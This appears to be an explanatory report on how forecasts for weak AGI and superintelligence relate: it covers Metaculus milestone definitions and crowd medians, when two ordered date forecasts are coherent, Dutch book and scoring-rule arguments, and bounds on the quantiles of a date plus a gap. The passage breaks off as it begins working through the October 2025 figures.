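# Linked forecasts of weak AGI and superintelligence: when they are consistent and how to combine them

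## The milestones and the forecasts made about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence usually means AI that does such work much better than the best people. People disagree about exactly where either begins, so forecasters predict dates for milestones with written definitions. They often link two milestones, giving a date for a modest form of AGI ("weak AGI") and then either a date for superintelligence or the number of months from weak AGI to superintelligence.

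Many of the most cited forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter probabilities for future events and which combines the entries into one crowd forecast per question. In mid-2026 Metaculus displayed a median of 3 September 2027 for the first weakly general AI, meaning a 50% chance of arrival by that day, and a median of 28.1 months for the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030. But the site's median for "general AI", a stricter milestone than weak AGI though seemingly an easier one than superintelligence, was 8 November 2030. Together, these figures can give the impression that the crowd expects superintelligence ten months before general AI. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, discusses the same apparent inconsistency in an earlier set of these figures.

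Three medians are not enough to settle the matter. We also need to know what a median leaves out and what would have to happen for Metaculus to resolve each question.

### Probabilities over dates

A probability distribution over dates shows how sure a forecaster is, which a single answer such as "2029" does not. It divides 100% among the possible arrival dates, usually with some reserved for "much later, or never". For example, an invented forecaster might consider only three possible years for each milestone.

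| | Superintelligence in 2028 | Superintelligence in 2031 | Superintelligence in 2040 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI in 2027 | 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| Weak AGI in 2029 | 0% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weak AGI in 2032 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 20% | 35% | 45% | 100% |

The nine inner cells are the joint distribution, which gives a probability for each combination of a weak AGI date and a superintelligence date. Three of these cells are zero because this forecaster holds that superintelligence cannot arrive before weak AGI. The totals in the margins are the marginal distributions, which give the probabilities for each date alone. The right-hand column is for weak AGI and the bottom row is for superintelligence.

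The median is the earliest date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. For weak AGI, the cumulative probability is 40% by 2027 and 70% by 2029, so the median is 2029. For superintelligence, it is 20% by 2028 and 55% by 2031, so the median is 2031. Other quantiles are defined the same way, with a different percentage in place of 50%. The 25% and 75% quantiles are called quartiles, and about half the probability lies between them. The mode is the single most probable date, and it can be far from the median. In this example, the mode is 2027 for weak AGI and 2040 for superintelligence. Someone who reports a "most likely year" may mean either the median or the mode.

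A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how the chances of a stock market crash change if the Democrats win the next election. If weak AGI comes in 2027, only the top row of the table applies. That row adds up to 40%, so dividing each cell by 0.4 gives the chances for superintelligence, which are 50% for 2028, 37.5% for 2031 and 12.5% for 2040. If weak AGI comes in 2029 instead, they are two thirds for 2031 and one third for 2040. This doesn't imply that the first date causes the second, since both may come early simply because progress is fast.

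The row and column totals do not determine the individual cells. Suppose the forecaster changes the top row to 20%, 5% and 15%, and the middle row to 0%, 30% and 0%. All the totals and both medians stay the same, but the chance that superintelligence follows weak AGI within two years rises from 40% to 50%. Two people can therefore agree completely about each date and still disagree about the time between the dates, which this report calls the gap.

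### What counts as reaching each milestone

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, set the weak AGI milestone on Metaculus in January of that year. One AI system has to pass four tests:

- a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, from an old chatbot contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people
- at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences whose pronouns a reader can resolve only with common sense
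- the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
- the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which the system must learn from the screen and the ordinary controls, exploring all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

These conditions are modest compared with superintelligence, but they are so specific that a very capable system could leave the question open because nobody had run the right Turing test, or because its training data contained too many exam papers. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* thought that, conversely, a system that plainly lacks general intelligence could meet every condition. The commenter thought Metaculus might resolve the question too easily, which would favor people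 who expect AGI soon, or never resolve it because it is ambiguous, which would favor everyone else. The question's earlier title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, did not include "weakly", so an old citation of "the Metaculus date for AGI" may well refer to this milestone.

The general AI question has four harder tests, according to a February 2026 copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants may send text, images and audio, and the judges are told to do their best to unmask the machine. It must be able to direct suitable robotic hardware to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, using instructions written for humans. It must average at least 90% on a broad question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks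 and colleagues; an older wording also required at least 75% in every subject. Finally, it must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, with only its first answer to each counting.

All this has to come from "a single unified software system". The researcher Andy Matuschak quotes a clause explaining that the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress while it builds the model. This requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of specialized programs under one name.

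Two questions concern the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. One, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), is about the time until a "superintelligent artificial intelligence", defined as an AI that can perform any task humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in the field. Example tasks include professional sport, cooking and serving food, psychotherapy, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and designing software and AI. The AI qualifies even without having all these skills already, as long as it could learn or invent the capacity for any given task in less than seven days with the internet access and computing resources usual for AIs of its time.

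The superintelligence may also hand the work to sub-agents it designs, such as one for football and another for brain surgery, whereas a general AI must be a single integrated system. Strictly, then, an AI could meet the superintelligence definition without meeting the general AI one. In practice this seems unlikely, since an AI that can acquire any human skill within a week could presumably build a unified system as well. It therefore seems reasonable to treat general AI as arriving no later than superintelligence in this sense.

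The answer to the gap question depends on when weak AGI arrives as well as when superintelligence does. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* left open which definition of weak AGI the question uses. According to the commenters on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, it uses the definition from the weak AGI question, so the months are counted from the day a system passes all four tests, including the SAT and Montezuma's Revenge, and not from the stricter general AI milestone. One commenter argued that if nobody can say when weak AGI arrived, nobody can say how many months passed, even if a superintelligence clearly exists. A participant who had proposed a $10,000 bet on the definition replied that the bet concerned only the date of superintelligence, which needs no starting point.

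The second gap question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), is older. It also measures the time from a weak AGI, but to the first superintelligent oracle. An oracle usually means an AI that answers questions and does not otherwise act in the world. If that is the meaning here, the oracle should be the easier milestone to reach, because it would not have to play football.

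### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of how AI might automate its own development, uses a different sequence of milestones. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind it, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower concepts.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the human coders on a project trying to build AGI. If it were dropped into the present day and the human coders were removed, the project would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, while spending at most 5% of its computing power on the replacement. The second milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can automate all AI research and development. Its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from them, must be as valuable as if every human researcher on the project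 were as good as the best one. It gets 1% of the project's computing power for this. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so by definition the second milestone cannot come before the first.

The other two milestones concern general abilities. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's working test is whether the AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs on half of the country's AI-relevant computing power, but it need not do all of the jobs at once.

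Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, must do the same 95% at a much higher level: its lead over the best human has to be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. The AI Futures Project measures such leads in standard deviations. One takes the AI's percentile within an imaginary, infinitely large human population and converts it with the inverse of the normal curve. If *s* stands for the resulting score, the condition is

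*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)].

ASI is defined as scoring three times as high as the best human, on a scale where the median professional scores zero. If the best human is four standard deviations above the median, the bar for ASI is twelve above it. The "median professional" is hypothetical. It is the median person among everyone who took the SAT, if they had all trained for the job. Using the actual members of each profession instead would make the bar depend on the profession's size and selectivity.

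Neither this definition of ASI nor Metaculus's definition of superintelligent AI implies the other. An AI that equals the best human at every task would meet Metaculus's definition but fall far short of ASI. An AI that outthinks everyone but cannot produce a robot fit for professional football within a week could be ASI without meeting Metaculus's definition. The starting points also differ, because an Automated Coder does not need to be able to play Atari games and a weakly general AI does not need to be able to run a software project. The years from Automated Coder to ASI and the months from weak AGI to superintelligent AI are therefore different intervals, and forecasts of them cannot be compared just by converting the units.

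### The crowd's figures

Metaculus calls its combined forecast the community prediction. It uses only each person's latest forecast and gives more weight to newer ones. On a question about a date or a number, each person enters a whole probability distribution, and Metaculus takes a weighted average of these distributions. The displayed median and quartiles are those of the average, not those of a typical forecaster. For example, if half the weight belongs to people who are sure of the late 2020s and half to people who are sure of the 2040s, the community median may fall between those periods, at a date nobody favors.

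The October 2025 figures below come from the question pages of casens and Anthony, and the later ones from a list of AGI questions on Metaculus. Each entry gives the median, the quartiles in brackets, and the number of forecasters.

| Question | Late October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 27 Sep 2027 (9 Apr 2026 to May 2031); about 1,700 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 to 1 Nov 2029); about 1,800 |
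| General AI | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 to Jun 2045); about 1,800 | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 to Oct 2036); about 1,900 |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligent AI | 32.8 (9.46 to 135); 332 | 28.1 (8.45 to 117); 357 |

Small movements in these forecasts mean little, since around the same days in October 2025 the weak AGI median also stood at 17 October 2027, three weeks later than the figure in the table. The oracle question then had a median of 22.4 months from 240 forecasters, with quartiles of 5.02 and 159 months. Its median is shorter than the one for superintelligent AI, as expected for an easier target, but its upper quartile is longer, at 159 months against 135. The longer upper quartile may be due only to different people answering the two questions.

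The weak AGI question was still open in mid-2026, when the crowd's lower quartile was 23 September 2026. That date has since passed, which gives a real example of conditional forecasting. If no qualifying system had appeared by then, the crowd would have to drop the 25% of its probability on earlier dates and scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. The new median would be the old 62.5% quantile, which lies between September 2027 and November 2029. The absence of a qualifying system would be enough to move the median later.

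The gap forecast is skewed toward longer gaps. In mid-2026 its median was about 28 months, with the lower quartile about 20 months below that and the upper quartile about 89 months above. The spread is more even in ratios, with the median 3.3 times the lower quartile and the upper quartile 4.2 times the median. The crowd seems unsure of the gap's order of magnitude, so "28 months, give or take a year" would badly misdescribe its view.

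The tails of these forecasts also hold a good deal of probability. In mid-2025, when the median was 29.9 months, Metaculus showed a 12.1% chance that superintelligent AI would take more than 600 months (50 years) and a 1.2% chance that it would take less than about a day. For the oracle, Metaculus showed 14.6% beyond 30 years in early 2025. The probability beyond the upper limit isn't assigned to specific dates, so computing an average gap requires first deciding how long "more than 50 years" is. The median avoids this problem, which is a good reason to publish it, but it is the same whether the last eighth of the probability is for a gap of 51 years or for superintelligence never arriving.

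About 1,800 people have forecast the date of weak AGI and 357 have forecast the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, so at least four fifths of those who forecast the date did not forecast the gap. The gap question also doesn't specify when weak AGI arrives. Each of the 357 had to suppose that it does arrive and give a single distribution of months to cover every possible arrival date, whether 2027 or 2045.

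## When two ordered dates are consistent

Suppose superintelligence cannot arrive before weak AGI. Then every possible future that has superintelligence by the end of 2030 also has weak AGI by then, and the same goes for any other year. The chance of superintelligence by a given year therefore can't be higher than the chance of weak AGI by that year. If *F*(*t*) is the chance of weak AGI by year *t* and *G*(*t*) is the chance of superintelligence by then, the condition is

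*G*(*t*) ≤ *F*(*t*) for every *t*.

Two forecasts are coherent if at least one joint distribution has them as its marginals and gives no probability to superintelligence coming first. The inequality is necessary and sufficient for coherence.

In terms of quantiles, the condition is that each quantile for weak AGI must be no later than the same quantile for superintelligence. This makes published forecasts easy to check. In the mid-2026 figures from Metaculus, weak AGI comes before general AI by 18 months at the lower quartile, 38 months at the median and almost seven years at the upper quartile.

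Checking only the medians can miss a violation. Suppose a forecaster's medians are 2029 for weak AGI and 2032 for superintelligence. The forecaster gives a 15% chance that weak AGI never officially arrives, because perhaps nobody will run the tests, but is 95% sure of superintelligence by 2060. The chance of weak AGI by 2060 is then at most 85%, lower than the 95% for superintelligence. Either the forecaster has made a mistake or doesn't believe that weak AGI must come first.

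### A sure gain from badly ordered prices

Suppose a market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by the end of 2030. The superintelligence contract costs 20 cents and the weak AGI contract costs 15 cents, implying probabilities of 20% and 15%. A trader who sells one superintelligence contract and buys one weak AGI contract has 5 cents left over.

| By the end of 2030 | Trader receives for weak AGI | Trader pays for superintelligence | Net gain with the 5 cents |
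|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has arrived | 0 | 0 | 5 cents |
| Only weak AGI has arrived | $1 | 0 | $1.05 |
| Both have arrived | $1 | $1 | 5 cents |

The trader gains at least 5 cents in every outcome and needs no opinion about how fast AI will progress. The trader needs only the order constraint, which rules out a fourth row in which superintelligence arrives without weak AGI.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti based a general argument on trades like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he identified a person's degree of belief with the price at which the person would take either side of a bet. He called beliefs incoherent if some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Such a set, called a "Dutch book", always exists when the prices break the rules of probability. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse,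 that no Dutch book exists when the prices obey those rules. De Finetti concluded that people's beliefs ought to obey the rules of probability, so anyone who holds both the 20% and the 15% should change at least one of them.

The theorems are sound, but the conclusion about what people ought to do is easier to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can refuse to bet, or may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit the mistake. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that the same prices would guarantee the person a gain if the two parties swapped sides in every trade, which he calls a "Czech book". He repairs the argument by assuming that people accept favorable bets as well as exactly fair ones, but this doesn't answer the objection that a person can refuse to bet.

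Most Metaculus forecasters are in that position, because they enter probabilities rather than trade with one another. Even the site's tournaments involve little money. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that the human participants in a Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026 shared $5,000. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth, had earned more than that since June by trading a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, wherever its AI's forecast differed from the price. A trader like that might remove a 5-cent inconsistency from a market, but an inconsistency of that size could last for years on a site where forecasters aren't paid.

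Small violations could persist in a market too. If the trader has to set aside enough money to cover every outcome, the two trades tie up 95 cents until the end of 2030 to earn 5 cents. That is a return of about 1.3% a year over four years, before fees.

### Why it matters to people who never trade

Adding up the probabilities shows the mistake without any bets. The chance of weak AGI by 2030 is the chance that both milestones have arrived by then plus the chance that only weak AGI has. Because superintelligence can't arrive before weak AGI, the chance that both have arrived is the chance that superintelligence has, which is 20%. For the total to be 15%, the chance that only weak AGI has arrived would have to be −5%.

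An argument from accuracy leads to the same conclusion and suits a site that scores its forecasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* distinguishes such arguments from betting arguments, which evaluate beliefs by the results of acting on them. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that gets a better score whatever happens. The result holds for every "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report their real probabilities.

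The best-known proper rule is the squared error, or Brier score. If someone puts probability *p* on an event, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. A person who believes the probability is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.2425 for reporting 65%, so exaggerating raises the expected penalty. If the penalty were the absolute error instead, the same exaggeration would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

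For the two forecasts about 2030, the penalties under the Brier score are as follows.

| By the end of 2030 | Superintelligence 20%, weak AGI 15% | Both at 17.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has arrived | 0.0625 | 0.06125 |
| Only weak AGI has arrived | 0.7625 | 0.71125 |
| Both have arrived | 1.3625 | 1.36125 |

The pair on the right has the lower penalty in every row. If we plot the chance of superintelligence on one axis and the chance of weak AGI on the other, the three possible outcomes are the corners of a triangle, at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points inside it or on its edges. The point (0.20, 0.15) lies just outside. The nearest point of the triangle is (0.175, 0.175), which is where the 17.5% comes from, and moving there brings the forecast closer to all three corners. Distance is defined differently under a different scoring rule, so the point may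 change, but Predd and colleagues show that an incoherent forecast can always be replaced by a coherent one that scores better in every outcome. They also show that no rival forecast can beat a coherent one in every outcome.

This is a weak incentive, because the improvement is only 0.00125 in two of the three rows and forecasters get no score until a question resolves. Anthony's weak AGI question could stay open until 1 January 2200. As an argument about beliefs, though, it seems hard to reject, since nobody who cares about accuracy has a reason to keep the first pair of numbers after noticing the problem. But the problem may be hard to notice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that people are irrational when they merely miss a complicated logical connection, and whether one long list of resolution criteria implies another can be such a connection.

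### How to build a joint distribution that respects the order

The inequality is also enough, though this is less obvious. If two forecasts satisfy it for every year, they can be combined into a joint distribution that always puts the first date at or before the second. *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (Colonius, 2015) gives this simple version of the result, which is a special case of a theorem in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (Strassen, 1965).

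One can build such a distribution by drawing a number *u* uniformly at random between 0% and 100% and having each milestone arrive at its own *u* quantile. If *u* is 50%, both arrive at their medians. Weak AGI arrives by year *t* exactly when *u* is at most *F*(*t*), which has probability *F*(*t*), so its forecast is unchanged. The same is true of superintelligence. Since each weak AGI quantile is no later than the matching superintelligence quantile, weak AGI never arrives after superintelligence. *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) uses this construction to prove the result.

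For the invented forecaster in the previous section's table, matching the quantiles gives five combinations.

| Random number *u* | Weak AGI | Superintelligence | Probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 2027 | 2028 | 20% | 1 year |
| 20% to 40% | 2027 | 2031 | 20% | 4 years |
| 40% to 55% | 2029 | 2031 | 15% | 2 years |
| 55% to 70% | 2029 | 2040 | 15% | 11 years |
| 70% to 100% | 2032 | 2040 | 30% | 8 years |

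The same random number can be used for any number of milestones. A chain such as weak AGI, general AI and superintelligence is therefore coherent if each neighboring pair satisfies the inequality, provided the milestones do come in that order.

The matched version is only one possibility, and it makes the two dates depend on each other as strongly as they can. Arnold, Molchanov and Ziegel (2019), in *Bivariate distributions with ordered marginals*, describe all the joint distributions that keep the dates in order. If the last possible date for weak AGI comes before the first possible date for superintelligence, the dates can depend on each other in any way or be independent. If the two ranges of possible dates overlap, the dates can't be independent, because a late enough weak AGI rules out an early superintelligence.

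In the extreme case, a forecaster gives exactly the same distribution for both dates. Arnold and colleagues show that the two milestones must then arrive at the same moment in every possible future. Someone who enters the same curve for both because the milestones seem about equally hard has forecast a gap of zero, probably without meaning to.

In the example with three dates each, the order constraint leaves only a little freedom in how the dates are paired. Weak AGI in 2032 must be paired with superintelligence in 2040, and superintelligence in 2028 with weak AGI in 2027. These two pairings fix half of the probability. Depending on how the rest is paired, the chance that superintelligence follows weak AGI within two years can be anywhere from 35%, as in the matched version, to 50%.

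Two dates "a few years apart" are therefore almost always coherent. If a forecaster gives only two medians, in the right order, one can always draw two full curves through them that satisfy the inequality. If the forecaster gives full curves and the second is the first moved later, they also satisfy it. Curves violate the inequality when they have different widths and cross.

Even then, the violation is often tiny. Suppose both forecasts are bell curves, with weak AGI centered on 2030 with a standard deviation of six years, and superintelligence centered on 2033 with a standard deviation of four. The cumulative curves cross in 2039, at about 93%. After that, superintelligence has the higher chance, which breaks the rule, but never by more than about 1.1 percentage points. A forecaster could fix this by moving about a point of probability. A large violation needs a more drastic cause, such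 as the 15% chance the earlier forecaster gave to weak AGI never arriving.

### The distance between medians is not the median gap

The expected wait between weak AGI and superintelligence is the difference between their mean dates, which can differ from the difference between their medians. Suppose weak AGI is 1, 3 or 9 years away and superintelligence is 2, 6 or 10 years away, each with probability one third. The medians are 3 and 6 years, which are three years apart, but the means are about 4.3 and 6 years, so the expected wait is about 1.7 years.

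The order constraint leaves only one way to pair these dates. Superintelligence in year 2 can only follow weak AGI in year 1, because the other two weak AGI dates are too late. Weak AGI in year 9 can only precede superintelligence in year 10. That leaves weak AGI in year 3 paired with superintelligence in year 6. The gaps are 1, 3 and 1 years, so the median gap is one year, a third of the three years between the median dates. The two median dates happen to belong to the same future, which has an unusually long gap.

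The error can also go the other way. In the matched table above, the medians are 2029 and 2031, two years apart, but the median gap is four years. The probability that the gap is at most one year is 20%, rising to 35% for two years and 55% for four. The median gap falls to two years if the same totals are arranged to give 30% to weak AGI in 2029 followed by superintelligence in 2031.

The difference between two average dates equals the average wait between them. In the first example the average dates are 4⅓ and 6 years away, and the difference, 1⅔ years, is the average of the three waits of 1, 3 and 1 years. This holds for any joint distribution as long as the averages exist, which they don't if a forecaster gives some probability to "never". It doesn't generally hold for medians. Metaculus's mid-2026 medians for weak AGI and general AI were 38 months apart, but that doesn't mean the crowd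 expected a typical wait of 38 months. To learn what wait forecasters expect, one has to ask them about it separately, as in the question about months from weak AGI to superintelligence.

### Whether weak AGI has to come first

All of this has assumed that superintelligence can't arrive before weak AGI. If it can, the trade at the start is no longer safe. Should superintelligence arrive by 2030 without weak AGI, the trader pays out a dollar, receives nothing, and loses 95 cents. The inequality then needs an extra term:

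*G*(*t*) ≤ *F*(*t*) + *r*(*t*),

where *r*(*t*) is the chance that by year *t* superintelligence has arrived and weak AGI has not. A forecaster can coherently give superintelligence 20% and weak AGI 15%, but only by giving at least a 5% chance to superintelligence arriving by 2030 without weak AGI.

That sounds less absurd when the milestones are specific tests than when "weak AGI" just means a less able AI. A system could be far better than any person at research and still be unable to control a robot. It would then fail the robotics test for general AI, but it might count as superintelligent under a definition limited to cognitive tasks.

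The Metaculus question on weak AGI doesn't require robotics, but it does require a system to play an old video game. In early 2026, gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, a summary of a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, reported that a 1984 Atari game, probably Montezuma's Revenge, was the only test that AI had not clearly passed. This is weak evidence about the Metaculus question, which requires one system to pass every test, because the summary counts passes by different systems, such as GPT-3 on the pronoun test and GPT-4 on the SAT.

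Forecasters evidently expected AI to reach some game-playing milestones before weak AGI and others after it. In late 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which is about learning the game in under half an hour, was 29 April 2026. That was well over a year before the weak AGI median, so those forecasters apparently didn't see this game as the last obstacle to weak AGI, though there were only 62 of them. The median for winning the puzzle game Portal 2 on a first run was May 2029, more than a year and a half after the weak AGI median.

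Under casens's definition of superintelligent AI, a missing skill shouldn't delay weak AGI for long, since such an AI could learn Montezuma's Revenge within a week. Superintelligence could still come first for reasons unrelated to skill. For example, the system's training data might include too many SAT exams, which greater ability can't change afterward. The weak AGI question also requires someone to test the system and announce it publicly, so a company could secretly build a superintelligence before that question resolved.

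The gap question's scale has no negative values, so a forecaster who thinks superintelligence might come before weak AGI can only put that probability below the lower limit of about a day. The crowd put 1.2% there. If forecasters did use that range for a reversed order, the crowd thought it very unlikely, and the extra term in the inequality could account for a violation of about one percentage point, not five. But some forecasters may have ignored the possibility because the question's wording assumes that weak AGI comes first.

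A question writer can avoid the problem by building the order into the definitions, as the AI Futures Project does when it requires a Superhuman AI Researcher to also qualify as an Automated Coder. A forecaster with two existing questions can instead replace the later milestone with "the date by which both have arrived". This date can't come before weak AGI, so the original inequality applies again. But it may not be the date people care about, since even if superintelligence arrived first, the combined milestone wouldn't be reached until an AI had also met the Atari game requirement for weak AGI. The forecaster who gave superintelligence 20% and weak AGI 15% by 2030 could give the combined milestone at most 15%.

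## Adding a gap to a date

Instead of forecasting two dates, a forecaster can forecast the date of weak AGI and the gap between it and superintelligence. As long as the gap is never negative, superintelligence can't arrive before weak AGI, so any forecast of the date is coherent with any forecast of the gap. If *X* is the time until weak AGI and *Y* is the gap, superintelligence is *X* + *Y* away. The median of that sum is harder to work out, because it usually depends on which gaps occur with which dates.

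A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* pointed out that the crowd's medians would not have to add up even if the same people answered every question and each of them was consistent.

### Six ways to pair three dates with three gaps

Suppose weak AGI is 2, 4 or 12 years away and the gap is 1, 3 or 15 years, each with probability one third. The medians, 4 and 3 years, add up to 7 years. If each date always comes with its own gap, there are six ways to pair them.

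| Gap if weak AGI takes 2 years | Gap if it takes 4 years | Gap if it takes 12 years | Years until superintelligence | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 3, 7, 27 | 7 | 12.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 5, 5, 27 | 5 | 12.33 |
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 3, 19, 15 | 15 | 12.33 |
| 15 | 1 | 3 | 17, 5, 15 | 15 | 12.33 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 5, 19, 13 | 13 | 12.33 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 17, 7, 13 | 13 | 12.33 |

The mean is the same in every row because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, here 6 and 6.33 years. The median varies from 5 to 15 years. Mixtures of these pairings can't move it outside that range, because totals below 5 and totals above 15 each have probability at most one third. Only the combination of 2 years and 1 year gives a total below 5, and a total above 15 requires the 15-year gap, which has probability one third.

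If the date and the gap are independent, all nine combinations are equally likely. The totals are 3, 5, 5, 7, 13, 15, 17, 19 and 27 years, and their median is 13, almost twice the sum of the medians. Superintelligence arrives within seven years only if neither the 12-year wait for weak AGI nor the 15-year gap occurs, which has a chance of two thirds times two thirds, or 44%. When the date and the gap rise together, as in the first row, the two long delays occur in the same third of cases, so the chance is 67%.

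The median of the sum equals the sum of the medians in some cases. If a later date always comes with a longer gap, this is true of the median and every other quantile. It is also true of the median if the date and the gap are independent and each has a symmetric distribution. But forecasts of AI dates and gaps usually have a long tail on the late side, so adding their medians usually gives too early a date if the two are independent.

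Other quantiles don't add in general either. *The Sum of the Sandbags Doesn’t Equal the Sandbag of the Sum* gives a budgeting example in which each department asks for enough money to be 90% sure of covering its costs. The total is then about 99.99% likely to be enough, because the departments rarely all overspend in the same year. The article adds that the error can go the other way with asymmetric distributions.

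### Why the mean is not a way out

Means always add, but forecasters who give any probability to "never" have no mean to report. Suppose the 15-year gap in the example becomes "never". The median is still 7 years if the date and the gap rise together and still 13 if they are independent, but the mean no longer exists.

Metaculus's forecasts have this problem for both quantities. In mid-2025 Metaculus showed a 1.5% chance that weak AGI would come after 2200. In November 2024, the median forecast on casens's question about the gap to superintelligent AI was 42 months, with a 10.7% chance of a gap of more than 600 months. That 10.7% alone contributes at least 64 months to the mean. Even with the rest of the probability placed as low as the quartiles allow, the mean is about 98 months, more than twice the median. If any of the 10.7% stood for "never", the mean was not finite.

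### Limits on the sum when the dependence is unknown

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked how much one can say about a sum from the distribution of each part, without knowing how the parts depend on each other. Makarov gave the exact answer in *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables* (1981). Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer found a simpler proof in *Best-possible bounds for the distribution of a sum* (1987).

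Let *A*(*s*) be the *s* quantile of the first date, *B*(*t*) the *t* quantile of the gap, and *C*(*p*) the *p* quantile of the later date. Then

largest *A*(*s*) + *B*(*t*) with *s* + *t* = *p*  ≤  *C*(*p*)  ≤  smallest *A*(*s*) + *B*(*t*) with *s* + *t* = 1 + *p*.

Here *p* is the quantile we want, such as 50% for the median. We can choose any *s* and *t* between 0% and 100% that add up to the required total, which for the median is 50% on the left and 150% on the right. Every choice on the left gives a valid lower limit, so we keep the latest one, and every choice on the right gives a valid upper limit, so we keep the earliest. *A*(0%) is the earliest possible first date, and *B*(0%) is the shortest possible gap.

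The upper limit is easiest to understand with *s* and *t* both at 75%. The chance that weak AGI comes after its upper quartile is at most 25%, and so is the chance that the gap exceeds its own upper quartile. The chance that at least one of these happens is therefore at most 50%, however they depend on each other. So there is at least a 50% chance that neither happens and superintelligence arrives no later than the sum of the two upper quartiles, which means its median date can't be later than that sum.

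The same reasoning gives the lower limit. With *s* and *t* both at 25%, there is at most a 50% chance that weak AGI comes before its lower quartile or that the gap is shorter than its lower quartile. The median date for superintelligence therefore can't be earlier than the sum of the two lower quartiles. Setting *s* to 50% and *t* to 0% gives a simpler limit, the median date for weak AGI plus the shortest possible gap.

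In the 2-4-12 example, the best lower limit is the median date plus the shortest gap, 4 + 1 = 5 years. The best upper limit is the latest date plus the median gap, 12 + 3 = 15 years. These are the same limits we found by listing the pairings.

No tighter general limits are possible. Frank and colleagues construct a joint distribution for each limit using a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, complete this argument. If *X* and *Y* are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *Y* is always 1 − *X*, the sum is always exactly 1, so the chance of a sum below 1 is zero but the chance of a sum of at most 1 is 100%. A construction that reaches the limit for "before" a date may therefore fail for "on or before" it. Zhang and Richardson prove that joint distributions can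 still get arbitrarily close to the limit, so the distinction makes no practical difference for AI forecasts.

The limits apply to one quantile at a time. A dependence that makes the median as late as possible generally doesn't do the same for every other quantile. Frank and colleagues show that one joint distribution can reach a limit at every quantile only if the date or the gap is certain. So it would be a mistake to treat the line through all the upper limits as a pessimist's forecast. Finance uses these limits to find the worst total loss on two investments when nobody knows how the losses are related. According to *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023), the upper limit is called "worst VaR" in finance, where VaR means value at risk, a quantile of the loss.

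The median of the sum can vary widely even when neither distribution is skewed. Frank and colleagues also work out the limits for two bell curves. If both have the same standard deviation, their formulas allow the median of the sum to be up to 1.35 standard deviations earlier or later than the sum of the medians. With standard deviations of four years, the difference can be more than five years in either direction.

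Some forecasters might divide the wait into three parts, such as the time to weak AGI, the gap to general AI and the gap to superintelligence. Kreinovich and Ferson, in *Computing Best-Possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum of Several Variables*, show that finding the tightest limits on a sum of several variables is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. A cruder limit is easy to calculate. The chance that at least one of the three parts exceeds its 83.3% quantile is at most 50%, so the median total wait can't be longer than the sum of those three quantiles.

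### The October 2025 figures

On 28 October 2025, casens's question page listed a median date of 27 September 2027 for weak AGI and a median gap of 22.4 months to a superintelligent oracle. Adding the gap to the date gives August 2029. The medians and quartiles allow the following choices of *s* and *t*.

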